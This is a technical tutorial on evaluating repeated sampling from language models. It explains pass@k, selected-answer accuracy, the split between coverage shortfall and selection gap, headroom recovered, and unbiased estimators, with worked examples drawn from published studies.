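# Using pass@k and selected-answer accuracy to tell whether a model fails to generate correct answers or to pick them

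## Generators, verifiers and the two scores

Repeated sampling can improve a language model's answers without retraining the model. A program gives the model the same problem several times and returns one of the answers. Two scores measure the results. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Selected accuracy is the share for which the returned answer is correct.

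Pass@k can be much higher than selected-answer accuracy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested Codex-S, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). With one sample per problem, it solved 37.7% of the problems. When they drew 100 samples per problem and returned the program with the highest average log-probability per token (roughly, the one the model assigned the highest probability), 44.5% were solved. But 77.5% of the problems had at least one correct program among the 100 samples. So for a third of the problems, the model generated a correct program but the system returned a wrong one.

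### Why repeated samples differ

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token's probability is 87% at temperature T = 0.5, 64% at T = 1 and 45% at T = 2. Greedy decoding always picks the top token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so at T = 1 more than a third of draws produce one of the other three. The chosen token becomes part of the model's input for the next step, so one different draw early in a solution can lead to a different method and final answer.

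The formula is undefined at T = 0, and software usually treats that setting as greedy decoding. This should give the same text on every run, but often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reported that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 on a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts. All the runs agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The texts differed because server load changes how many requests the hardware processes together, which changes the order of some additions and therefore the rounding. These differences are a poor source of variety, but they mean a rerun may not reproduce the samples, so it is worth saving them.

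The best temperature depends on the number of samples. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 was best for a single sample and 0.8 for pass@100, because a varied set of attempts is more likely to contain a correct one. Published single-sample accuracy is often measured at a low temperature, in which case it is not the accuracy of a random sample from a set generated at a high temperature.

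### Generator, verifier, selector, grader

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one model, the generator, to write solutions to grade-school math problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each one by whether it reached the right final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to output the probability that a solution is correct. On a new problem, the generator writes 100 candidates (together, the pool), the verifier scores them, and the system returns the candidate with the highest score.

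The selector is the rule that turns scores into one returned answer. It has its own name because the same scores can be used with different rules. The remaining part is the grader, which is the answer key or set of hidden tests used in the evaluation to decide whether a candidate is correct.

Unlike the grader, the verifier doesn't have the answer key. Cobbe's verifier learned from the answer keys to the training problems, but when scoring a candidate for a new problem, it had only the question and the candidate. Verifiers include reward models (which output a number), general language models prompted to act as judges, automatically generated tests, and proof checkers.

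In programming, the verifier and the grader are easy to confuse because both may be tests. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) kept them separate in *SPoC*. Their system translated line-by-line pseudocode into C++ and could run its attempts against a few public tests before submitting a single program, which also had to pass hidden tests. The public tests acted as the verifier and the hidden tests as the grader. One example has five public tests and eight hidden ones, and a program that passes all five public tests can still be wrong.

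Sometimes one tool can fill both roles. A proof checker such as Lean can accept or reject a formal proof outside a benchmark as well as in one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) therefore points out that any gain in pass@k on such a task is also a gain for the user. But someone using autocomplete in a code editor has no tests for a function they haven't written yet, so they can't get the pass@100 of 77.5% that was measured with a benchmark's unit tests.

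### Common selectors

Five rules cover most systems:

- Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest verifier score.
- Majority vote returns the most common final answer and needs no verifier. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it for language models under the name self-consistency. It needs answers that one can match, such as numbers, so it does not carry over directly to essays or programs.
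- A score-weighted vote adds up the verifier scores behind each distinct answer and returns the answer with the largest total. *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) proposed a version of it for cases where most candidates share a mistake and a minority reason soundly.
- Pairwise comparison shows a judge two candidates at a time. In a knockout the winner advances, which takes N − 1 matches; comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2.
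- Test-based selection runs the candidates and returns one that passes the available tests.

The choice of selection rule can matter as much as the verifier. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) drew 32 candidates per problem on the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition. A single candidate was right 51.9% of the time, while best-of-N reached 60.8%, majority vote 66.6% and the score-weighted vote 68.8%. Best-of-N and the weighted vote used the same verifier but finished eight points apart, so low selected-answer accuracy may be due to the rule rather than the verifier.

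Evidence on pairwise comparison is mixed. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, ran knockout tournaments over eight candidates, with several judge prompts voting on each match, one for each aspect of quality. Judges tend to favor a candidate for its position in the prompt, so each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its vote was random if its two verdicts disagreed. The method came first in 14 of 15 combinations of generator and task, ahead of majority vote, a reward model and yes-or-no approvals by judges using the same aspects. On written mathematical proofs, however, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a strong grading model scoring each proof separately beat both knockouts and all-pairs comparison. The judges and tasks differed, so both results may hold.

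### The scores in symbols, and on one problem

Take n problems with k candidates each. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the grader marks candidate j for problem i as correct and 0 if not, and let $s(i)$ be the candidate that the selector returns for problem i. Then

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_{ij}$$

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\, c_{ij}$$

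$$\text{selected accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_{i,s(i)}$$

Pass@1 is the accuracy of one candidate picked at random. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, define the last two quantities in the same way, except that they call selected accuracy the "success rate". Many papers call pass@k "coverage". (When there are more than k samples per problem, a less noisy estimate of pass@k is possible.)

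One of the competition problems in Guan and Du's paper makes a convenient example. In how many ways can the numbers 1 to 7 stand in a circle so that no two neighbors have a product above 20, counting rotations and reflections as different? The 7 can only stand between 1 and 2, which gives two arrangements of its neighbors. The other four numbers then fit in four orders, and the 7 can take any of seven positions, so the answer is 2 × 4 × 7 = 56. A solver who forgets the rotations gets 8. Suppose a generator produces the following pool, with invented verifier scores:

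| Candidate | Final answer | Verifier score | Grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 0.90 | wrong |
| 2 | 56 | 0.80 | correct |
| 3 | 8 | 0.20 | wrong |
| 4 | 56 | 0.70 | correct |
| 5 | 8 | 0.15 | wrong |

Two of the five candidates are correct, so this problem's pass@1 is 0.4. Its pass@5 is 1, and would be 1 with only one correct candidate. Its selected accuracy depends on the selector. Best-of-N returns candidate 1, which is wrong. Majority vote returns 8, also wrong, by three votes to two. The score-weighted vote gives 56 a total of 1.50 against 1.25 for 8, so it correctly returns 56. A knockout would take four matches, and its result would depend on the judge and perhaps on the draw.

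Had all five candidates said 8, every one of these rules would have returned 8.

### Why pass@k is a ceiling

The bound follows from the definitions. The selector returns one member of the pool, and no member can be more correct than the best one, so $c_{i,s(i)} \le \max_j c_{ij}$ for every problem. Averaging over problems gives selected accuracy ≤ pass@k. The two are equal when the selector returns a correct candidate whenever the pool contains one. Pass@k is therefore the accuracy of a perfect selector. Chen and colleagues also describe it as the result of letting an oracle that knows the unit tests pick the best of k samples.

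The argument holds only if both scores come from the same pools and the same grader, and the system returns one of the candidates unchanged. A system that merges two candidates, repairs one, or has the verifier write a new answer can get a problem right when every candidate in the pool is wrong, so its accuracy can exceed pass@k.

A bad selection rule can score below pass@1, which is the average score from picking at random. Chen and colleagues found that ranking programs by their total log-probability, instead of the average per token, could do slightly worse than a random pick.

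### Where the measures came from

Chen and colleagues credit the pass@k metric to Kulal and colleagues, who called their measure "success rate at B". It is the share of programs that the system gets accepted within a budget of B attempts at compiling and running. The system had to submit a single program, chosen with the public tests and checked on the hidden ones, so the measure looks closer to selected-answer accuracy than to what pass@k means now. Kulal and colleagues also found that, in one of their two test sets, 44.8% of the programs had at least one line for which none of the 100 candidate translations was right, so even an unlimited search of those candidates could have solved only about 55.2%.

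The Codex paper gives the modern definition of pass@k and introduces HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests. In the same year, Cobbe and colleagues used the same measure in mathematics under the name "test@N", the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N guesses. They tracked it because a verifier can only find correct solutions that the generator has produced. When they trained the generator for too long, test@100 fell sharply while the accuracy of a single guess kept improving.

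### Improve the generator or the verifier?

Anyone who runs such a system has limited money and time to divide between the generator (a better model or more samples) and verification (a better verifier or more checks per candidate). The two scores help to show whether generation or verification is holding the system back.

In the AIME experiments, Montgomery and colleagues found that a small verifier that only outputs a number added about 2% to the computation needed to write 32 solutions. A verifier that writes a critique of each solution used over 50% more computation than writing the solutions did. They conclude that at ordinary compute budgets, extra samples help more than extra verification, but that extra verification helps more once the gains from sampling run out.

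*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives a rough idea of when a weak verifier starts to hurt accuracy. If the verifier accepts or rejects each candidate, the accuracy lost to wrongly accepted answers is at most the number of samples times the average rate at which it accepts a wrong answer. At a rate of 1%, the loss is at most five percentage points with five samples. With 100 samples the bound reaches 100 points, so it no longer guarantees anything.

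A third option is to have the verifier model answer the question itself, and neither score measures how well that would work. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found cases in which the verifier model did better this way and cost less to run, because it no longer had to read the candidates. It is worth measuring a strong model's own pass@1 before paying to use it as a verifier.

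## Splitting errors into failures to generate and failures to select

When a system returns a wrong answer, either its pool had no correct candidate or the selector passed over one. No error can be of both kinds, so the error rate is the sum of their rates, and we can use pass@k to calculate how much each contributes.

### The two parts of the error rate

For problem i, let $u_i = \max_j c_{ij}$, which is 1 if the pool contains a correct candidate, and let $r_i = c_{i,s(i)}$, which is 1 if the returned candidate is correct. Then

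$$1 - r_i = (1 - u_i) + (u_i - r_i)$$

Because $r_i$ can't exceed $u_i$, each bracket is 0 or 1, and they are never both 1. Averaging over all problems gives

$$1 - \text{selected accuracy} = (1 - \text{pass@}k) + (\text{pass@}k - \text{selected accuracy})$$

The left side is the error rate. The coverage shortfall, 1 − pass@k, is the share of problems with no correct candidate. The selection gap, pass@k minus selected accuracy, is the share of problems where at least one candidate was correct but the system returned a wrong one.

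In an invented test of 200 problems with 16 candidates each, 150 problems have at least one correct candidate, and the selector returns a correct one for 90 of those. Pass@16 is therefore 75% and selected accuracy is 45%. The 55% error rate consists of a 25-point shortfall (the 50 problems with no correct candidate) and a 30-point selection gap (the 60 problems where the selector returned a wrong candidate although a correct one was available).

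These numbers apply only to 16 samples. With more samples, some of the 50 uncovered problems would get a correct candidate. If the selector chose a wrong answer for any of these, that problem would move from the shortfall to the gap, even with the same verifier.

### Selected accuracy as a product

Conditional selection accuracy is the selector's success rate on the problems where it could succeed:

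$$A = \frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sum_i u_i}$$

In the example it is 90/150, or 60%. Pass@k is $\sum_i u_i / n$, so when we multiply the two, the sum of the $u_i$ cancels:

$$\text{selected accuracy} = \text{pass@}k \times A$$

Here that is 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45.

The product form lets us calculate the gain from each repair. A perfect verifier would raise A to 100% and close the whole selection gap, adding 30 points. Full coverage would raise pass@k to 100%, but the selector would still have to pick correct answers to the newly covered problems. If A stayed at 60%, full coverage would add 0.60 × 25 = 15 points. Eliminating the remaining 10 points of error would require both repairs.

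So working on the larger of the shortfall and the gap can be the wrong choice. Suppose pass@k is 60% and A is 50%. The shortfall is 40 points and the gap is 30, but a perfect verifier would add 30 points, while full coverage would add only 20. A perfect verifier adds more than full coverage whenever pass@k is higher than A.

The 15 points in the example are optimistic. They assume that the selector does as well on the newly covered problems as on the old ones, but problems that defeated 16 samples are probably harder, and their pools would probably contain few correct candidates. Results from Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, point the same way. They drew four samples per problem from small open models on three sets of math problems, and compared majority vote with a much larger model that judged the candidates whenever they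 disagreed. Dividing their accuracies by pass@4 gives:

| Problem set | Pass@4 | A, majority vote | A, larger model as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade school) | 94.5% | 93.7% | 99.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition) | 68.8% | 82.0% | 95.9% |
| JEEBench (Indian engineering entrance exam) | 41.8% | 57.4% | 87.8% |

Both selectors did worse on the harder sets, even among problems with a correct candidate. (The judge's figures may be too high, because half of the problems were altered versions that were included only if the same model had solved them.) If the selector in the invented example picked a correct answer on only 30% of the 50 newly covered problems, full coverage would add 7.5 points instead of 15.

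The 30 points from a perfect verifier are an upper limit too, since few verifiers come close to perfect.

### Headroom recovered

A conditional selection accuracy of 60% is less impressive than it sounds, because a random pick would also sometimes be correct. If pass@1 in the example is 30%, a random pick has a conditional selection accuracy of 30/75, or 40%, which is the baseline for the selector's 60%.

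Headroom recovered makes the comparison directly. For a baseline accuracy b,

$$\text{headroom recovered} = \frac{\text{selected accuracy} - b}{\text{pass@}k - b}$$

With pass@1 as the baseline, this is (45 − 30)/(75 − 30), so the selector recovers a third of the headroom.

Another advantage of headroom recovered is that problems on which every candidate is correct don't affect it. Suppose that all 16 candidates are correct for 40 of the 150 covered problems, so no selector can fail on those. On the other 110, the selector succeeds 50 times, or 45%, so the easy problems account for part of its 60% success rate on all 150. A random pick would succeed on about 20 of the 110. The headroom recovered on those 110 problems is therefore (50 − 20)/(110 − 20), or a third, the same as on all 150.

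The result depends on the baseline. If majority vote scores 40% on the same pools, the verifier recovers 5 of the remaining 35 points, or 14%. If majority vote scores 50%, the figure is −20%, which means the verifier does worse than majority vote and isn't worth paying for.

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, provides a clean case, because Hou controlled how good the verifier was. A model with a billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 512 grade-school math problems. The verifier was the answer key itself, with a chosen share of its verdicts flipped at random. Pass@1 was 20.9%, majority vote scored 45.5% and pass@32 was 77%. With no flips, best-of-32 matched pass@32, as it should. Here is what happened with flips:

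| Verdicts flipped | Selected accuracy | Headroom recovered from pass@1 | Headroom recovered from majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 53.1% | 57% | 24% |
| 30% | 28.7% | 14% | −53% |

Hou reports the figures relative to pass@1. The verifier with 30% of its verdicts flipped has some value by that measure, but choosing the most common answer would work much better.

One selector that Agrawal and colleagues tested asks the model that wrote the candidates to pick the most consistent one. On JEEBench it scored 22.0%, against 20.5% for a single sample and 24.0% for majority vote. It recovered 7% of the headroom above a single sample but −11% of the headroom above the vote, so a figure for headroom recovered means little unless the baseline is stated. For problems with matchable answers, majority vote is usually the fairer baseline, because it takes almost no extra compute once the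 samples exist.

Headroom recovered is also a net figure. A selector gains when it replaces a wrong baseline answer with a correct one (a fix) and loses when it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one (a break). Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, counted fixes and breaks on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, using the first of five candidates per problem as the baseline. Three runs produced 2,888 pools of five candidates. The first candidate was correct in 72.3% of the pools and at least one candidate was correct in 84.1%, which left 339 pools that a selector could fix.

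| Selector | Selected accuracy | Fixes | Breaks | Headroom recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model from the generator's family | 75.8% | 199 | 98 | 30% |
| Tests written by a model | 75.0% | 80 | 2 | 23% |
| Public tests supplied with the problem | 80.5% | 235 | 0 | 69% |

The language model and the model-written tests have similar accuracy as selectors, but they make different errors. The language model picked a correct program in well over half of the fixable pools, then lost half of that gain by discarding correct first answers. The written tests rarely changed anything. The first step in improving the language-model selector should probably be to make it replace the baseline's answer less readily, which wouldn't help the written tests.

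The possible loss is also limited. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a selector can replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one only if the candidates disagree. Compared with majority vote, it can therefore lose at most the share of problems where the majority answer is correct but disputed, and gain at most the gap between majority-vote accuracy and pass@k. When all the candidates agree, a system can skip the verifier because any choice gives the same answer.

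### The Codex result from 2021

The same calculation applies to Chen and colleagues' Codex-S result. The system ranked programs by the generator's own log-probabilities, so it had no separate verifier.

| Quantity | Invented example | Codex-S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass@1 | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Selected accuracy | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Pass@k | 75.0% | 77.5% |
| Coverage shortfall | 25.0 points | 22.5 points |
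| Selection gap | 30.0 points | 33.0 points |
| Conditional selection accuracy | 60.0% | 57.4% |
| Headroom recovered from pass@1 | 33% | 17% |
| Gain from a perfect verifier | 30.0 points | 33.0 points |
| Gain from full coverage, same A | 15.0 points | 12.9 points |

The two columns are close except for headroom recovered. A random Codex-S sample was already correct more often, so the ranking accounts for less of the final 44.5%. Chen and colleagues took the 77.5% as a sign that "accurate code samples can be selected via heuristic ranking", but their own ranking closed only about a sixth of the gap between a random sample's accuracy and 77.5%.

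### Headroom doesn't depend on a verifier

The difference between pass@1 and pass@k is the selection gap of a system that picks at random from each pool of k answers. Neither score uses a verifier, so the difference is the same whether the verifier applied to those pools is perfect or useless. It therefore isn't evidence that verification is weak, though people sometimes cite it that way.

Headroom depends on how a generator's successes are spread over the problems. Suppose a model is right 58% of the time. If it always solves the same 58% of problems and always fails the rest, pass@5 is also 58% and the headroom is zero. If it has a 58% chance of solving each problem on each independent attempt, pass@5 is 1 − 0.42⁵, or 98.7%, and the headroom is about 41 points.

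Real models fall in between. Terminal-Bench 4 is a set of 66 tasks that AI agents carry out in a computer terminal, such as debugging code or configuring a system. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, two models released in September 2026 score almost the same on single attempts, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 57.9%. But *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) reports that going from pass@1 to pass@5 adds 13.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra therefore solves 47 tasks at least once in five attempts, and Fable 5.1 solves 52.

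So Fable 5.1 has more to gain from a good selector, because its successes vary more from one attempt to the next. GPT-6 Astra solves a smaller set of tasks more reliably. Neither figure is evidence of how well either model, or any other selector, could pick out the successful attempts.

The choice of tasks also affects headroom. The Terminal-Bench team dropped two tasks from the previous version because all the latest models solved them five times out of five. Those tasks had no headroom, so dropping them raises the average headroom.

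Measuring selection requires running a selector. Buvanesh and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on an older version of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1. The model made eight attempts at each task, then scored summaries of its own attempts in groups of four. As they spent more computation on scoring, selected accuracy leveled off about nine points below pass@8. This selection gap is specific to that model verifying its own attempts with that scoring method.

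### Two meanings of "generation-verification gap"

Papers use the name "generation-verification gap" for different quantities. Saad-Falcon and colleagues define it as pass@k minus selected-answer accuracy, which is the selection gap, so a large value is bad. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as accuracy after verification minus accuracy before, so a large value is good.

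The two definitions of the gap can give very different values for the same problem. In an example from Song and colleagues, a model answers a question about a babysitter's pay five times and is right three times, an accuracy of 60%. A verifier accepts three of the answers, two of them correct, so the accepted answers have an accuracy of 66.7%. Song and colleagues define the gap as the difference between these accuracies, which is 6.7 points. The other definition subtracts the accuracy of the selected answer from pass@5. If a system returns one of the accepted answers at random, it is right 66.7% of the time, while pass@5 is 100%, so the gap is 33.3 points.

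The two numbers add up to 40, the distance from pass@1 to pass@5. This is true in general when both definitions use the same pools and the same selection method:

$$\text{pass@}k - \text{pass@1} = (\text{selected accuracy} - \text{pass@1}) + (\text{pass@}k - \text{selected accuracy})$$

A better verifier, applied to the same samples, raises the improvement over pass@1 and lowers the selection gap by the same amount, although both are called the "generation-verification gap". Only the improvement over pass@1 can be negative, and Song and colleagues found that it was for some small models.

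They also define a relative gap, which is similar to headroom recovered. For each problem, they divide the improvement by the distance to a perfect score, then average over problems. A problem with no correct candidate counts as zero and lowers the average, even though no verifier could have helped. Headroom recovered instead divides by the distance to pass@k, which excludes those problems.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more loosely. It describes tasks such as mathematics and games as having a positive generation-verification gap because correct answers are hard to produce but relatively easy to check. In this sense, the gap is more a property of the task than a measured score. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects the idea to the difference between recall and recognition in human memory, and to the P versus NP question in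 computer science, which contrasts finding a solution with checking one. The only safe way to interpret a reported generation-verification gap is to look up the paper's formula.

"Oracle gap" is less confusing but also needs care. Hu uses it for the distance from a baseline answer to pass@k, which is headroom.

### Patterns and first readings

The table gives an initial interpretation of each common pattern as a starting point for investigation. For instance, a large selection gap may come from the verifier, the selection rule, or faulty grading.

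| Pattern | First reading | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low pass@k, small selection gap | Generation is the main limit. A better verifier can add little. | JEEBench with the larger judge in Agrawal and colleagues: pass@4 41.8%, selected 36.7% |
| High pass@k, large selection gap | Selection is the main limit. | Codex-S: pass@100 77.5%, selected 44.5% |
| Low pass@k, large selection gap | Both are weak. Compare pass@k with conditional selection accuracy and start with the lower one. | JEEBench with majority vote: pass@4 41.8%, selected 24.0% |
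| Pass@k barely above pass@1 | The candidates are nearly all alike, so no selector can help much. Try more varied sampling or another generator. | GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, in Hu: 3.0 points of headroom, with one shared answer in 87.5% of pools |
| Selected accuracy about equal to pass@1, pass@k much higher | The verifier's scores have almost nothing to do with correctness. | A verifier in Hou that checked only the answer's format: selected 21.3%, pass@1 20.9%, pass@32 77% |
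| Selected accuracy below pass@1 | The selector prefers wrong answers. Look for a reversed score or a parsing error first. | Codex programs ranked by total log-probability, in some cases |
| Selected accuracy above pass@k | A selector can't do this. The scores come from different pools or graders, or the system edits its answers. | A system that repairs the chosen program |
| Selected accuracy equal to pass@k, with a proof checker as verifier | All the measured errors are failures to find a proof. | Lean proofs of a fixed formal statement |

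In the Lean case, the selection gap is zero apart from bugs and time limits, so only more samples or a better generator can raise the score. But Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that not every proof is in a form Lean can process, and Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) and *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warn that a valid proof may not solve the original problem. If the evaluation also uses Lean as its grader, a proof of a mistranslated problem counts as a success in both scores, and the selection gap stays at zero.

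Problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof have a further loophole. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes answers that only restate the condition in the problem. For example, a model asked for all numbers whose square is 4 could reply "the set of all numbers whose square is 4" and give a proof that Lean would accept, even though the model hasn't solved the problem.

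## Measuring both scores on the same samples

The simplest way to get pass@k and selected accuracy from the same candidates is to sample once, save everything and calculate both scores from the saved file. Drawing more candidates per problem than the system will use, for example n = 50 for a system that uses k = 8, makes both estimates less noisy.

### The procedure

Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, and Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, a study of programming, work in roughly this order:

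1. Fix the problems, the grader and the main comparison before sampling. Someone who drops problems or adjusts the grader after seeing results can move either score, probably in the direction they hoped for.
2. Sample n candidates for each problem, independently and with the same settings. Save the full text as well as the extracted answer. For one model, Galanti and colleagues raised pass@1 from 9.2% to 26.7% just by using a better program to extract the code from the replies they already had.
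3. Freeze the pools. If each selector gets fresh candidates, a lucky batch can look like a better selector.
4. Label every candidate with the grader. Stopping at the first correct one is cheaper, but it leaves the number of correct candidates unknown, and the estimators below need that number. A candidate with no readable answer counts as wrong. Deleting it would inflate pass@1.
5. Score the same candidates with the verifier. If it crashes on a problem, apply whatever fallback the real system would use and keep the problem, or the two scores will cover different problems.
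6. Compute both scores at the same k. Subtracting best-of-10 accuracy from pass@100 counts some problems as selection errors even though the verifier never received a correct candidate.
7. Report an interval for the gap.

In steps 3 to 5, a script can easily attach the labels from one run to the scores from another, because two runs of the same model can produce files with the same name but different programs. Galanti and colleagues excluded four sets of pools from their paired analyses because duplicate runs had different labels.

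No selector can beat pass@k on the same samples, so every pair of scores is worth checking against that limit. One of Galanti and colleagues' results fails this check. For a heavily compressed model on LiveCodeBench, they report 37.2% selected accuracy with 8 candidates and model-written tests, but they report that only 35.4% of problems had a correct candidate among 50. They report that the candidates and labels matched, but the two figures can't both be right if they did.

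### Estimating pass@k

Suppose c of the n candidates for a problem are correct. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k for that problem as

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of k-candidate subsets that contain only wrong candidates. If n − c is less than k, no such subsets exist and the estimate is 1. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 for values of k up to 100.

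The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment is the true value. If each candidate is correct with probability p, the candidates in any given subset of size k are all wrong with probability $(1-p)^k$. Averaging over subsets doesn't change the expected value, so the estimator's expected value is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is the true pass@k.

Putting the observed success rate c/n into that last formula gives $1-(1-c/n)^k$, which underestimates pass@k on average. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem and n = k = 2, the true pass@2 is 75%, but this estimate averages 62.5%.

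| Candidates | Probability | Unbiased estimate | 1 − (1 − c/n)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both wrong | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| One correct | 50% | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both correct | 25% | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The shortcut gives the wrong result in the middle row. The pool contains a correct answer, but the shortcut in effect samples with replacement, so it allows the same wrong candidate to be drawn twice. Chen and colleagues found that some error remains even when n is more than five times k. Because the error shrinks as n grows, drawing more samples can make a model seem to improve even though the model hasn't changed.

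The binomial coefficients are huge for n = 200, so it is safer to compute the same quantity as a product:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \prod_{i=n-c+1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{i}\right)$$

The estimator applies to one problem at a time, and the benchmark's score is the average over problems (*Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, 2026). Pooling the candidates from all problems before applying the estimator would treat every problem as equally hard, which can greatly overstate pass@k.

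The estimator also assumes that the candidates are independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes the misuse of setting n to the number of test cases run on a single program, since those are not separate attempts. The assumption also fails when an agent reads its failed attempt before trying again. In that case, the score should use the first k attempts in the order they happened. Yue and Qu do this even for ordinary samples, computing their results for 8 candidates from the first 8 of 16. This is valid but noisier, because it uses one subset per problem while the estimator uses all of them.

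With n = k, each problem's pass@k estimate is either 0 or 1. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates the worst-case error for several benchmarks and recommends an n of two to four times k.

### Estimating selected accuracy for a fixed ranking

Best-of-N with a verifier that scores each candidate separately has a matching formula. Rank the n candidates from the highest score to the lowest. The candidate at rank i wins a subset of k if the subset contains it and the other k − 1 members all come from the n − i candidates ranked below it. The expected selected accuracy is therefore

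$$\text{selected accuracy at }k = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{candidate }i\text{ is correct}} \frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) derives this formula from the pass@k estimator. *V-STaR* (2024), a paper on training verifiers, uses an equivalent formula. This replaces the older method of repeatedly drawing k solutions and picking one, which the paper describes as noisy and compute-intensive.

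Suppose a problem has ten candidates, the system uses five, and the correct candidates are at ranks 3 and 7. There are 252 ways to choose the five.

| Rank | Grader | Subsets it wins | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | wrong | 126 | 0.500 |
| 2 | wrong | 70 | 0.278 |
| 3 | correct | 35 | 0.139 |
| 4 | wrong | 15 | 0.060 |
| 5 | wrong | 5 | 0.020 |
| 6 | wrong | 1 | 0.004 |
| 7 | correct | 0 | 0 |
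| 8 to 10 | wrong | 0 | 0 |

Of the 252 subsets, 56 have no correct candidate, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.778. Selected accuracy is 0.139, and every correct selection is the candidate at rank 3. The correct candidate at rank 7 is never selected, because its subset would need four lower-ranked candidates and there are only three. A random pick would be correct with probability 0.2, so the ranking is worse than chance on this problem.

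Overall, the verifier doesn't rank the candidates badly. If we pair each correct candidate with each wrong one, the correct one scores higher in 9 of the 16 pairs, or 56%. But a verifier that does better than chance on pairs can still be harmful as a selector, because best-of-N depends almost entirely on the top of the ranking, and here the top two candidates are wrong.

You can test a program for this formula by moving the correct candidates to the top of the ranking. The result should then equal pass@k. In the example, the candidates at ranks 1 and 2 are selected in 126 + 70 = 196 of the 252 subsets, which gives 0.778.

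Ties need care, especially with verifiers that output only yes or no. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, note that an ordinary sort favors whichever tied candidate comes first in the file. They instead give each tied candidate the average share of the ranks the tied group occupies. If the top three candidates in the example had equal scores, each would get (0.500 + 0.278 + 0.139)/3, or 0.306. A program that relied on file order could give the correct candidate anything from 0.139 to 0.5. A program that sorts pairs of score and label might put the correct candidate first in every tie, which would inflate selected accuracy throughout.

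### Votes and comparisons between candidates

The formula works because a candidate's score doesn't depend on which other candidates are present, but the winner of a majority vote depends on the whole subset. Suppose the two correct candidates in the example give the same answer and the eight wrong ones give eight different answers. A vote among all ten always returns the correct answer, by two votes to one. A subset of five contains both correct candidates only 22% of the time. It contains exactly one 56% of the time, and the vote is then a five-way tie with a one-in-five chance of returning the correct answer. Selected-answer accuracy with five candidates is therefore 0.333. Comparing the ten-candidate vote's accuracy of 1.0 with a pass@5 of 0.778 would make the vote look better than a perfect selector.

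So the vote has to run on subsets of size k. An evaluator can draw a few thousand random subsets of each pool, run the vote on each, and average the results, with no new model calls. The same goes for a score-weighted vote.

For a knockout tournament, a judge can compare all 45 pairs of the ten candidates once, and a program can then simulate tournaments from the saved verdicts. A judge that reads all k candidates together needs a new call for every subset, so it may be practical to test only a few subsets. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) had the same problem in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* with a selector that groups programs by their behavior, and they ran it on five subsets for each value of k.

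### Temperature and other sampling settings

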